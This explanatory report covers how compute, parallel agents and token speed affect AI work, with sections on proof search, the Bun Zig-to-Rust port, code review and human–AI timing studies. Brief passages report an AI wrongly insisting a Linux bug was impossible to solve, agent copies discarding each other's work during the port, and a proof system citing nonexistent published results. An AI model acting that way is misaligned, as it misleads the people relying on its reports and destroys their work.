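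More reasoning before each check also improved results. On 100 problems from the Putnam, an undergraduate mathematics competition, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 89 with low reasoning effort and 99 with high effort. The cost per solved problem fell from $20.63 to $5.34 because the model made far fewer failed attempts to compile a proof.

Once a proof has a plan, separate workers can prove its parts. *LeanMarathon* (2026) used this method to translate existing proofs into Lean. One run launched 58 workers over 19 rounds and cost $257. It averaged about three workers per round, so adding a hundred more would probably not have shortened the run much. All 16 problems that required changes to the plan came from two parts of the proof.

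### Simulated experience for robots

A simulator can also produce experience faster than the real world does. If a robot simulator advances in steps of 10 milliseconds and each step takes 1 millisecond to compute, one copy runs ten times as fast as real time. With enough hardware, a thousand copies produce 10,000 hours of experience per hour. Running more copies lets the robot try more movements or a training run collect more data, but it does not make any single simulated movement finish sooner.

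Using a simulator with exact rules, Braun's chess program played 3.25 million games against itself in 2.5 days on eight GPUs, or about 15 games per second. A person who played ten games a day would need almost 900 years to play as many.

However, a robot simulator can be inaccurate. Suppose a wheeled robot moving at 2 metres per second has to stop before a wall. Its braking distance is v²/(2μg), where v is its speed, μ is the friction coefficient between wheels and floor, and g is the acceleration due to gravity. With μ set to 0.8 in the simulator, the robot stops in about 25 centimetres, so a plan to start braking 30 centimetres from the wall looks safe. If the real value is 0.6, the robot needs 34 centimetres and hits the wall. Running a million more simulations with μ still set to 0.8 would not correct the error.

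A more extensive search can make simulator errors more harmful, because it is more likely to find plans that work only if those errors are present. Developers can give each copy of the simulation a different friction coefficient and look for a plan that works in every copy. If the coefficients go down to 0.5, the robot has to leave 41 centimetres to brake. It is then safe on more floors but brakes earlier than necessary on most.

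### Latency on a real robot

A robot's surroundings keep changing while it computes its next movement. In *ELASTIC*, Li, Swamy and colleagues (2026) studied robots whose control models refine random noise into a movement over several steps, much as diffusion models do with images. Using more steps makes the movement more precise, and generating more candidate movements makes it more likely that one is right. A second model, the verifier, picks which candidate to carry out.

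Steps must run in order, so each adds latency. Candidates can in principle run at the same time, but a robot carries limited hardware. Li and colleagues cite a system in which running 16 candidates took more than four times as long as running one, even with specialised software.

ELASTIC trains a small additional model to decide, at every moment, how many steps and candidates to use. Its training maximises

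reward = estimated value of the movement − α × L − β × (P − 1)

L is the number of steps taken by the slowest candidate, P is the average number of candidates in progress, and α and β are their respective weights. In a simulated task in which a robot arm moves a can, the trained model used more steps while the arm grasped the can. It used more candidates just afterwards, when the arm could move towards either the goal or the edge of the table.

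In a test on a real robot arm, the task was to put a purple mug in a basket and ignore a blue one. The original control model succeeded in 45% of 20 trials. Generating ten candidates and choosing the best raised the success rate, and ELASTIC matched that improvement with 34% less latency. A fixed setting of two steps and ten candidates performed about as well as the full ten-candidate method and was faster than the original model, which used one candidate and ten steps. Much of the reduction in latency therefore came from removing unnecessary steps. Adapting to the situation helped more on a smaller compute budget, where a fixed setting of two steps and four candidates did worse than ELASTIC at similar latency. With 20 trials per method, small differences could be due to chance. Li and colleagues identify the verifier as the main limit, because errors in its scores weaken both the choice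 of movement and the training.

### From exact rules to open problems

Games have a fast, exact simulator, a short list of legal moves, and an undisputed result. Formal mathematics also has an exact check but lacks much of the rest. A proof may need a definition or intermediate result that nobody has written down, so the program cannot simply list the possible moves. AlphaProof Nexus has succeeded mostly in areas such as combinatorics and number theory, where Lean's library is mature and problems often split into manageable parts.

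Progress is also harder to recognise in a proof than in chess. Tsoukalas and colleagues examined highly rated but unfinished proofs and found that the system often moved the whole difficulty into one unproved step that restated the problem. Some others relied on supposedly published results that did not exist. Lean kept both kinds of proof from counting as solutions, but the ratings had still directed the search towards them.

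Even an exact checker tests only the statement it receives. Moalla and colleagues' system "disproved" the Poincaré conjecture, which is a proven theorem, because the Lean version of the statement lacked a necessary condition. A stronger search is more likely to find such mistakes. Finding them helps correct the statements but does not solve the intended problem.

Most open problems also remain out of reach at current budgets. In *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the best model solved 2 of 68 problems at $300 per attempt, an expected cost of roughly $10,000 per solution. Outside mathematics and software, many questions have no exact checker. A proposed drug needs a laboratory test, and a new policy may take years to show its effects. Faster computers can shorten these waits only if someone first builds a simulator accurate enough to replace part of the test.

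## Observations of large-scale use

An experiment can vary the number of attempts or the length of reasoning and keep everything else the same. Records of ordinary use lack that control, but they cover work too large or expensive for most experiments. They can show that a piece of work is feasible and where people and machines had to wait, but they rarely show what would have happened without the additional compute. For example, a company that finishes a project in two weeks with sixty agents has usually not run the same project with six agents or none.

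Many such records also come from the companies that sell the models. These companies choose which projects to describe, and outsiders can check only some of the figures.

### Paying for more attempts at open problems

*FrontierMath Erdős* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that, with mathematical results from AI, "successes are announced and failures are not." For example, OpenAI acknowledged failed attempts at other major problems but did not disclose how many, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*.

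Epoch AI, a research organisation that tests AI models, created the FrontierMath Erdős benchmark partly to supply the missing data on failed attempts. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives results for five models on all 68 problems. Each model had one attempt per problem to produce a proof or disproof in Lean, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours per attempt. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra produced the two solutions mentioned earlier, and the other models solved nothing. All of Astra's unsuccessful attempts reached the spending limit before the time limit.

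The attempts also cost more than Epoch AI intended. Astra had no published price during the test, so the software used GPT-5.6 Sol's rate, which turned out to be about half of Astra's. Unsuccessful attempts actually cost $545 to $572 each. Epoch AI later recalculated the costs and left one solution out of the score because it had cost $405.

Epoch AI then made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and varying the agent's setup. Over all attempts, including the benchmark run, Astra solved five problems:

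| Problem number | Successful attempts | Cost of each success | Working time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 | 27 and 84 hours |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 | 5 to 19 hours |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 | 8 to 17 hours |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 | 20 hours |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 | 41 hours |

Problem 1, which dates from 1931, concerns sets of n whole numbers in which every selection has a different sum, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in such a set must be at least some fixed fraction of 2^n. Astra disproved this by constructing, for any given fraction, a set whose largest number is less than that fraction of 2^n.

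The attempts cost more than $220,000 in total, or about $44,000 per solved problem. The 14 successful attempts cost less than $4,600 in total, so about 98% of the money went to failed attempts.

Larger budgets and repeated attempts both seem to have helped. Every solution to problems 1, 548 and 571 cost more than $300, so a $300 limit would have stopped those attempts before they succeeded. Other attempts at the same problems failed, so a single long attempt might also have failed. The attempts differed in too many ways to separate the two effects.

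Success rates also varied widely between problems. Astra solved problems 74 and 126 on every attempt, while 56 others remained unsolved after a total of 172 attempts, two to five for each problem. So few attempts are weak evidence about any one problem, because a problem that Astra solves one time in three would still go unsolved in three attempts about 30% of the time.

Requiring a formal proof adds work. When an OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem, the written proof was 18 pages long. A later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to derive a deep result that Lean's library lacked. A model may therefore find an argument but run out of money before formalising it.

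By 29 October 2026, 17 of the 68 problems had been solved by anyone, with or without AI, according to the benchmark page of *FrontierMath Erdős*. Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs that month. Other efforts had therefore solved several problems that Astra did not solve within Epoch AI's budgets. The count does not include costs or failed attempts for outside solutions, so it cannot show how much compute they took.

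### Porting half a million lines of code

Agents can also divide one large project among themselves. In May 2026, Jarred Sumner had copies of Anthropic's Claude translate Bun, the widely used toolkit he created for running and testing JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Rust's compiler rejects many of the memory errors that had caused crashes in Bun.

Sumner (2026) reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that the port of 535,496 lines took 11 days from start to merge. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, so this is a company's account of its own product, although the commit history records much of the work.

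One engineer oversaw the port, which used about 50 workflows. In a typical workflow, one copy of Claude carried out a task, two others looked for mistakes, and another applied the corrections. At most four workflows ran at once, each with 16 copies, for a peak of about 64.

| Stage | Work in parallel | What had to wait |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Analysis of how each data structure uses memory | Translation waited for a rulebook and a trial on three files |
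| Translation | 1,448 files | Very little, since the old code already existed |
| Compiling | About 16,000 errors, grouped by file | Fixes waited for a reorganisation into about 100 modules and for compiler output |
| First start | Failures in separate commands | Tests waited until the program could start |
| Testing | About 100 test files at a time | The merge waited for a full pass on six platforms |

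Translation was the easiest stage to divide, and it took only a small part of the 11 days. Sumner's hourly log shows about 800,000 added lines on 4 May, the first day of commits, and the finished change added about a million. None of the code worked at first, and most of the remaining time went into making it compile, start and pass its tests. The Pragmatic Engineer newsletter article *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* puts the translation at about two days and fixing the compiler errors at about 12 hours.

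Running more copies also caused conflicts between them. Two minutes into the full translation, one copy ran a command that set aside the others' unfinished work, and another discarded changes. Giving each copy its own version of the project would have filled the disk, so Sumner set up four shared versions and banned the commands that had caused the conflicts. Later, one slow search could freeze the disk for minutes because he had forgotten to raise the machine's limit on disk operations. The test suite included tests that took over a minute and others that started 10,000 processes, and the machine crashed several times.

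The token count gives a rough idea of how much ran in parallel on average. The copies wrote 690 million tokens before the merge. At an assumed 50 tokens per second, one copy would need about 160 days of continuous writing to produce them. Over 11 days, that equals about 15 copies writing continuously, well below the peak of 64. The copies also spent time reading code and waiting for tools, and fewer of them ran at some stages.

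At list prices, the tokens cost around $165,000, not counting the machines or Sumner's time. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year to do the port. But he says the team would never have spent that year on it and would have kept fixing bugs one at a time. Without the AI system, the port would therefore probably not have happened, and his estimate of a year is not a measured speed-up.

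The project had unusually good ways to check its results. The old program showed what the new one should do, and the existing tests, which didn't depend on either language, made over a million checks on each platform. Even so, Sumner lists 19 new bugs, all since fixed. One came from an instruction inside a debugging check, which ran in every Zig build but which Rust removed from release builds.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, did not begin using the Rust version until 17 June, almost five weeks after the code was merged. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) confirmed the switch by finding the names of 563 Rust source files in his installed copy. On 19 July, he noted that Bun's own users could still get the Rust version only as a preview.

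### A company that set out to double its output

Bun's port had one engineer in charge and an automatic test for most mistakes. Most companies rely on code review, in which a developer proposes a change as a pull request and colleagues normally read it before someone merges it into the product.

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis.

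Pull requests per active developer rose 2.09-fold, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. To estimate how much of this came from AI, He et al. measured how each developer's output changed after they started using AI tools, then divided that by the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same. For example, if a developer's output grew 1.5 times and their colleagues' output grew 1.2 times, the estimated effect would be 1.25 times.

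The main estimate is that AI multiplied developers' output by 1.46 at the level of use in April 2026. Output rose about 12% when a developer started using AI, and the rest of the gain came as use accumulated. This second part is less certain, because productive developers may simply use the tools more. Two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted, give average gains after adoption of 14% and 18%. Neither is statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate an effect that grows over time.

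Token use grew much faster than output. Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending on Claude Code rose about 20-fold, from $42 to $856 per developer, while pull requests per developer rose 1.7-fold.

Reviewers could not keep up as the company's pull requests grew 3.1 times and the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. Human reviewers left written comments on about 39% of pull requests before the increase and 21% after it.

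Since 21% of 3.1 is about 0.65, the number of pull requests with written comments rose by roughly two thirds, only slightly more than the number of reviewers. Each reviewer therefore commented on about as many pull requests as before. Much of the additional code received either an approval without comments or an automated review.

The queue for careful review also grew. Before the increase, the slowest tenth of pull requests with human comments took more than about 63 hours from first commit to merge. This figure peaked at 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. The company's overall delays fell again because more pull requests bypassed human review. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes than before, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But many defects don't lead to reversals, especially those that take a long time to appear.

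Open-source projects can avoid a review queue by reviewing less. In the projects that *On Autopilot?* (2026) examined, most pull requests that people wrote with AI closed without an explicit review. They also closed faster than those that people or AI systems wrote alone.

### Review, integration or demand

More pull requests may not lead to more software in use. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked the gains from AI tools, from lines of code to published releases, for more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing platform GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier, because a comparison group from the same year could have included many people who used AI privately.

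The table shows the estimated combined effect of automatic code completion, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work on their own.

| Measure | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

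Demirer and colleagues explain the decline with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with further effort, such as review. If the previous stage produces A times as much and the further effort stays the same, the output of the next stage grows by a factor of

(θ × A^ρ + 1 − θ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here θ measures how strongly the next stage depends on the previous one's output. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of that output can replace further effort. Demirer and colleagues estimate σ at 0.25, so ρ is −3. With θ at 0.5, for example, 2.8 times as much code raises the next stage's output by 24%, and unlimited code would raise it by only 26%. If σ were 0.5, the formula would be identical to Amdahl's law with θ as the accelerated share, and output in this example could at most double. The estimate of 0.25 therefore implies a tighter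 bottleneck than Amdahl's law does.

The estimate shows how quickly the gain shrinks but not why. The largest drop, from 17.3 to 3.9, is between lines and files, before any colleague reviews the work. Part of that drop may reflect longer code. At the company He and colleagues studied, the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61. A developer who does twice as much work on one project also produces more pull requests without adding a project.

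Integration could explain part of the gap between pull requests and releases. A release usually bundles many changes, and a team that publishes once a month may keep that schedule however much code it writes. If pull requests grow by a factor of 2.5 and releases by a factor of 1.3, the average release contains about 1.9 times as many pull requests. The number of releases may therefore understate how much new software reaches users. He and colleagues measured a bottleneck in review at their company, but the GitHub figures cannot show how much of the overall decline review causes.

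Demirer and colleagues also looked at demand in four marketplaces: the Apple App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge. The number of new apps has increased since mid-2025, sharply on the Apple and Chrome stores but hardly at all on SourceForge. Total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise on any of the four, and a larger share of new apps failed to reach even a modest audience. The data cannot show whether the additional apps are poor or users need more time to discover them. The data also exclude software that companies write for their own use, where demand may be different.

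### Eighteen reboots for a one-line fix

Some work has to wait for a machine even when no colleague needs to review it. In 2026 Linus Torvalds, creator of the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system), used AI to trace a bug in a driver for Intel graphics chips. *4,400 tokens a second will not fix your agent’s last 18 boots* (Nakamura, 2026) retells the case from a press report of Torvalds's note on the fix. The fix changed one line, which had rounded a number up instead of down. Finding that line took 18 reboots and 24 patches that added debugging information. The AI did much of the analysis but repeatedly reported that the bug was impossible to solve, and Torvalds kept the search going.

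Such a search is mostly sequential because the output of one boot determines what to look for in the next. A programmer can put several probes into one boot, as Torvalds presumably did, since he had more patches than boots. Several machines could also test separate guesses at the same time, if the bug appears on all of them.

Nakamura gives no times, so this estimate of the benefit from faster token generation uses assumed ones. Suppose each boot and test takes 5 minutes, and the model writes 2,000 tokens before each one at 50 tokens per second. Eighteen rounds then take 102 minutes, including 90 minutes of booting and testing. A model that wrote the same text ten times as fast would save only about 11 minutes.

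It could also use the speed to reason more before each boot. Suppose writing ten times as much helped it choose better probes and halved the number of boots to nine. The search would take 51 minutes at ten times the speed, but 105 minutes at the original speed, because the longer reasoning would use up the time saved on boots.

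## Timed comparisons of AI systems with people

Sumner estimated, without a timed comparison, that three engineers would have needed a year to port Bun. Measuring how much faster an AI system is than a person requires timing both on the same task. Few studies do this, so writers often compare how fast a model writes with how fast people talk, read or react.

### How fast people react, speak and read

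Woods, Wyma and colleagues (2015), in *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time*, asked 1,469 adults in New Zealand to press a button as soon as a target appeared on a screen. The average reaction took 231 milliseconds, or 213 after subtracting monitor and mouse delays. They estimated that people took about 131 milliseconds to notice the target and spent most of the remaining time moving the finger.

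Francis Galton measured average reaction times between 181 and 189 milliseconds in the 1880s and 1890s. Many recent studies found longer times, and some researchers concluded that people had become slower. Woods and colleagues attribute much of the difference to delays in computer equipment. After correction for these delays, their youngest participants averaged 200 milliseconds, so human reaction times have probably changed little in more than a century.

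AI chat systems can take longer to begin a reply than people take to react by pressing a button. *Ultra Instinct*, a blog post about fast-reacting AI, puts the delay before the first token at about 500 milliseconds for large models and 200 to 400 milliseconds for smaller ones. The comparison is loose, because pressing a button requires less thought than starting an answer.

In *How many words do we read per minute?*, Brysbaert (2019) combined 190 studies totalling 18,573 participants and found that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words per minute and fiction at 260. A comfortable pace for a narrator is about 160 words per minute, but listeners still understand speech well at up to 275, according to studies cited in *A Lingering Question Addressed*.

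### Ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, put such activities on a common scale of bits per second. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. They define the information in one second of behaviour as

I = H(A) − H(A|C)

The entropy H(A) measures how uncertain an observer is about the person's next action. For example, eight equally likely actions give 3 bits. H(A|C) is the uncertainty that remains when the observer knows the task and everything the person has done so far. It counts as noise and is zero if the person makes no errors.

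A fast typist copies 120 words per minute, or 10 characters per second at five characters per word. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist conveys about 10 bits per second. The force of each keystroke doesn't count because it doesn't change the text.

A Rubik's cube has about 2^65 arrangements, so identifying one takes about 65 bits. Tommy Cherry inspected his cube for 5.5 seconds before setting a record for solving one blindfolded, so he took in 11.8 bits per second. The table includes further examples. The figures for average typing and for reading non-fiction are new calculations that use the same five characters per word and one bit per character.

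| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Typing, average of 51 words per minute | 4 |
| Memorising binary digits, record | 4.9 |
| Choosing which button to press | about 5 |
| Typing, 120 words per minute | 10 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube, record | 11.8 |
| Memorising a deck of cards, record | 17.7 |
| Reading non-fiction, 238 words per minute | 20 |
| Speaking, 17 languages | 39 |
| Recognising objects | 30 to 50 |

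Ten bits per second is therefore an order-of-magnitude estimate, and several of the lower figures come from champions. The estimate for speech is too high because it does not fully correct for the redundancy in language.

Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times (2024) that the estimate omits the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip, and that including them would give a far higher rate. He finds the argument convincing for conscious tasks.

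Jiang (2026) explains in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* that the estimate counts choices but not the work of carrying them out. Turning one face of a cube counts as one choice, though the person must precisely coordinate muscles, touch and sight to do it. A short sentence can also convey a lot because the listener already knows the context.

Another objection is that people think faster than they can move their fingers. Zheng and Meister reply that people who solve Rubik's cubes blindfolded spend about as long inspecting the cube as solving it, which would be unlikely if movement were the main limit. Jiang accepts the low rate of observable choices but notes that every measurement so far uses a natural body and a fixed task. It is still unknown whether people have a faster internal stream of plans or meanings.

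Zheng and Meister also argue that people consciously follow only one line of thought at a time. Even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another, although a player who could examine them all at once would have a great advantage. A program can use more processors to examine moves in parallel, as far as its search method allows.

People can also work faster through practice, tools and help from colleagues, none of which requires a faster brain. These can change the time a task takes far more than the differences in reaction time just described. The fastest typists are more than twice as fast as the average volunteer, partly because of practice, but they slow down sharply when the characters are random. An experienced cube solver uses a learned sequence instead of planning every turn. Notes reduce how much a person has to remember, a calculator does the arithmetic, and colleagues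 can work on separate parts of a project. A timed comparison therefore depends on which person takes part and what help they have.

### Why tokens per second do not measure thinking

Suppose a model solves a mathematics problem by writing 50,000 tokens. At 750 tokens per second, the top speed OpenAI gives for GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast, this takes 67 seconds. At a fourteenth of that speed, it takes about 15.5 minutes.

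If a token is three quarters of a word, the solution has 37,500 words, and a narrator would need almost four hours to read it aloud. The faster service is about 210 times as fast as the narrator, but this ratio does not measure problem-solving speed, because it would be the same for nonsense text and a person solving the problem does not speak 37,500 words. If a person needs 90 minutes to solve the problem, the model is about 80 times as fast on the faster service and six times as fast on the slower one. If the person finds a short solution and finishes in five minutes, the model on the slower service takes three times as long as the person.

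Models can need different numbers of tokens to solve the same problem. A model that needs 10,000 tokens and writes 150 per second takes about 67 seconds, the same as one that needs 50,000 tokens and writes 750 per second.

Bits per second has a similar weakness, because the figure depends on what counts as information. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, or about 10 bits. If only the final answer counts, a model that finds it in 67 seconds works at 0.15 bits per second, far below the rate of a typist. Counting every token would give a figure thousands of times higher. Elapsed time to a correct answer avoids this problem.

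### Equal time budgets in RE-Bench

METR, a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, published RE-Bench in November 2024. The benchmark consists of seven machine-learning research tasks, such as making a program for a graphics chip run faster. Sixty-one human experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each. The program supplied at the start scores 0 and a strong reference solution scores 1, but scores can exceed 1.

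| Total time budget per task | Best AI agents compared with human experts |
|---|---|
| 2 hours | Agents scored four times as high |
| 8 hours | Experts scored slightly higher |
| 32 hours | Experts scored twice as high |

The agents, which used models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview, could write and test solutions more than ten times as fast as the experts. This speed helped most on the two-hour budget, perhaps because people needed much of that time to read the task and get a first version working. The experts made better use of additional time.

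Each of these budgets is the total time spent on separate attempts, of which only the best counts. Four experts who each work eight hours use a budget of 32 hours but can all finish the same day. The comparison therefore measures what people and agents achieve with the same total working time, which can differ from how long someone waits for the result.

RE-Bench's results are for 2024 models. METR now includes RE-Bench tasks in a larger collection, described in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that the collection cannot reliably measure performance on tasks that take people more than 16 hours. The experts' lead at eight hours has therefore probably disappeared. The collection does not include new scores for each time budget, so it cannot show whether people still gain more from extra time.

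### Contests with a clock

Contests give everyone the same time limit and have established grading rules. At the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, students had two sessions of four and a half hours, with three problems in each. Google DeepMind and OpenAI each reported that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems within those limits, scoring 35 of 42 points, enough for a gold medal. The olympiad's coordinators graded Google DeepMind's solutions, and OpenAI had three former medallists grade its model's solutions. A year earlier, Google DeepMind's systems had needed up to three days for some problems.

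At the world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest in September 2025, teams of three students had five hours to solve 12 problems. Each team shared one computer, and an automatic judge ran the submitted programs on hidden tests. The best student team solved 11 problems. OpenAI's models solved all 12, and Google DeepMind's solved 10, eight of them within 45 minutes.

People did better in another contest that summer. At the AtCoder World Tour Finals in July, contestants had ten hours to write a program for a single optimisation problem, and an automatic system scored the quality of their solutions. The Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak won, and OpenAI's model came second.

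Neither company disclosed how much hardware its models used at the olympiad or the collegiate finals. At 50 tokens per second, one chain of thought can reach 810,000 tokens in four and a half hours, and a thousand parallel chains can reach 810 million. Both would satisfy the time limit, but only the single chain resembles one contestant thinking for one session. The results show that the systems could deliver correct solutions in time, but not how much of the success came from faster steps, longer reasoning or more attempts.

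Organisers can also equalise other resources. Zheng and Meister note that StarCraft tournaments admit AI players only if they act no faster than a person can sustain. This limit makes the contest a better test of strategy but removes part of the speed advantage that a timed comparison might try to measure.

### What a time horizon measures

METR's time horizon measures task difficulty, expressed as the time a skilled person needs. It does not measure how long an AI agent can work. METR pays professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of their successful attempts. For some tasks, it uses estimates instead. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the method, used 170 tasks in software and research engineering.

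METR then runs each AI agent on the tasks, currently six times per task, and fits a curve to its success rate. If t is the human time for a task and h the agent's 50% time horizon, the curve has the form

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

The constant β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. With β set to 1 for illustration, the formula gives it an 82% chance on a 30-minute task and a 22% chance on an eight-hour task. Actual success rates vary more than the formula predicts. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 solved about a third every time and failed another third every time.

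The formula does not include the agent's running time. If the same model ran on chips ten times as fast, its time horizon would stay the same, unless the slower version had been hitting a time limit. A horizon that doubles from two hours to four does not mean the model works twice as fast or for twice as long.

METR also excludes long tasks that divide into many short ones. It counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as one-hour tasks, because many people or copies of a model could solve them in parallel. A typical long task for METR is debugging a complex system in which each fix exposes the next problem. The time horizon is therefore closer to a measure of the critical path than of total work.

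### When researchers timed both

METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks the agents complete. It doesn't publish exact running times because they vary greatly with the provider and the agent's setup. Agents are faster partly because they take fewer actions, often writing a program in one go and looking up less.

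*How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) recorded how long agents and people took on tasks from a range of occupations. On tasks that both completed successfully, agents took 88.3% less time, making them about 8.5 times as fast, and 96.4% fewer actions. Each agent action took roughly three times as long as a human one on average, perhaps because an agent can run an entire program in one action, while a person clicks or types many times.

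Results for office and programming work may not apply to tasks that require a mouse and a screen. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) sorts such tasks by how long a skilled person needs. Of the tasks that take a person less than half an hour, only 11.1% were easy for agents, while 44.4% were hard. Agents generally needed more steps on tasks that take people longer, but step counts don't measure how long the agents took.

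*cua-speedrun* (2026) did time agents that operate a computer, using 50 tasks from an earlier version of OSWorld. To separate the speed of the model from other delays, it also calculated how long each agent would take if every model generated 100 tokens per second:

adjusted time = time in the computer environment + tokens / 100

For example, an agent that spends three minutes waiting for programs and writes 12,000 tokens takes five minutes on this measure. A service that generates tokens ten times as fast would cut that to 3 minutes 12 seconds. The environment time can also include pauses that the agent itself requests.

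Models' own estimates are a poor substitute for such measurements. In *AgentTime* (2026), Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's Sol predicted how long they and a skilled person would need for various tasks. Fable 5's estimates for the person were about four times as long as those for itself, and Sol's were about three times as long. The models predicted almost no advantage for themselves on short tasks and roughly a tenfold advantage on long ones, but predicted that people would be faster at operating a desktop. In an extreme case, Fable 5 predicted eight hours for itself and 4,000 hours, or about two working years, for a person, although nobody timed a person on that task.

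Human experts can also misjudge how long tasks take. In *APEX-Agents* (2026), a benchmark of professional work, experts estimated that 96 sample tasks would take an average of 1.70 hours. Other experts who carried out the tasks took an average of 1.37 hours. An agent that finished in ten minutes would appear 10.2 times as fast as the experts based on the estimate, but 8.2 times as fast based on the measured time.

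### Failed runs, familiar work and quality

Ratios that cover only completed tasks leave out the time agents spend failing. In *BIABench* (2026), agents using GPT-5.6 Sol analysed biological images. Runs that scored at least 0.5 took a median of 10 minutes, while those that scored below 0.1 took 21. Within a given task, running time had almost no relation to the score, so longer work did not cause the low scores. Difficult tasks probably both take longer and fail more often.

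Suppose an agent succeeds half the time, taking 10 minutes when it succeeds and 21 when it fails. If it retries until it succeeds, it averages one failed run and one successful run, or 31 minutes. Compared with a person who always succeeds in an hour, the agent is six times as fast when it succeeds on the first try, but only about twice as fast on average.

The results also depend on which tasks and people are chosen. METR's tasks are self-contained and scored automatically, and agents do worse on messier work. METR times skilled people with about five years of relevant experience on average, but they don't know the project when they start a task. An employee who already knows the code could be much faster, which would reduce the agent's advantage.

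Two completed pieces of work may differ in quality. The savings projected in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* depend on agents reaching the desired quality, and the paper notes that people may still have to check the results. If an agent writes a report in 10 minutes and a person takes 85, the agent is 8.5 times as fast. If a colleague then spends 40 minutes checking and correcting the agent's report, while the person's needs no correction, the agent is only 1.7 times as fast.

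## Arguments about the speed advantage of digital minds

Arguments about digital minds mostly concern systems nobody has built, such as emulations of human brains or AI systems that match people at every kind of thinking, whereas timed comparisons describe the AI systems people use today. A mind that runs on a computer can move to a better one. Much of the debate is about how much this would speed up its thinking and, in turn, its work.

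### Faster thinking and broader thinking

In *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, Sotala (2012) uses as a baseline the smallest computer that would give a digital mind roughly the processing power and memory of a human brain. He counts everything beyond that as a hardware advantage and distinguishes sequential from parallel processing power.

A mind with twice the sequential power of a brain might think two seconds' worth of thoughts every second. Sotala expects this to matter most for urgent decisions, but argues that small differences also add up. He says that a mind that runs 10% faster gains more than a month each year. Ten percent of 365 days is 36.5 days, and the faster mind would finish a year of the slower mind's work in about 332 days.

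Sotala concludes that the faster mind would outcompete any rival with equal skills and resources. This assumes that the work consists entirely of thinking. If half the year goes to waiting for experiments or other people, the faster mind finishes only about 17 days early.

Extra parallel power may add little speed because of Amdahl's law, but Sotala still expects it to help. The brain is massively parallel, so general intelligence must involve at least some parallel algorithms. More parallel hardware might let a mind follow more trains of thought at once and weigh more considerations in a decision, much as a larger working memory would.

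As evidence, he cites correlations between brain size and intelligence in rats, in humans and across species. But those brains developed at different sizes, so the correlations don't show that adding hardware to an already developed mind makes it more intelligent. Extra chips improve a current language model's answers only if the system uses them for longer reasoning or more attempts.

### Speed superintelligence

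In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a speed superintelligence as a system that can do everything a human intellect can do, but much faster. His main example is a brain emulation on fast hardware. At 10,000 times human speed, it could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times human speed, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in just under nine hours.

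To argue that such speeds are possible, Bostrom compared the components of brains and computers. Neurons fire at most about 200 times per second, while a microprocessor runs at about two billion cycles per second, ten million times as fast. Nerve signals travel at up to 120 metres per second, and light is 2.5 million times as fast.

These figures come from measurements, but the claim that a mind made of faster components would think faster by a similar factor is an assumption. It holds only if the mind needs about as many processor cycles for each thought as a brain needs successive neuron firings.

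### Clock rates and tokens

Erdil (2024), in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, argues that such comparisons are misleading because a chip finishes nothing useful in one clock cycle. On Nvidia's A100, the GPU generation before the H100, even the smallest matrix multiplication takes about 4.5 microseconds, or more than 6,000 cycles. A multiplication large enough to use the chip efficiently takes about 100 microseconds. A language model with 100 layers must do at least 200 of these in a row for each token, which takes at least 20 milliseconds. The model can therefore write at most about 50 sequential tokens per second, and each takes at least roughly 28 million cycles.

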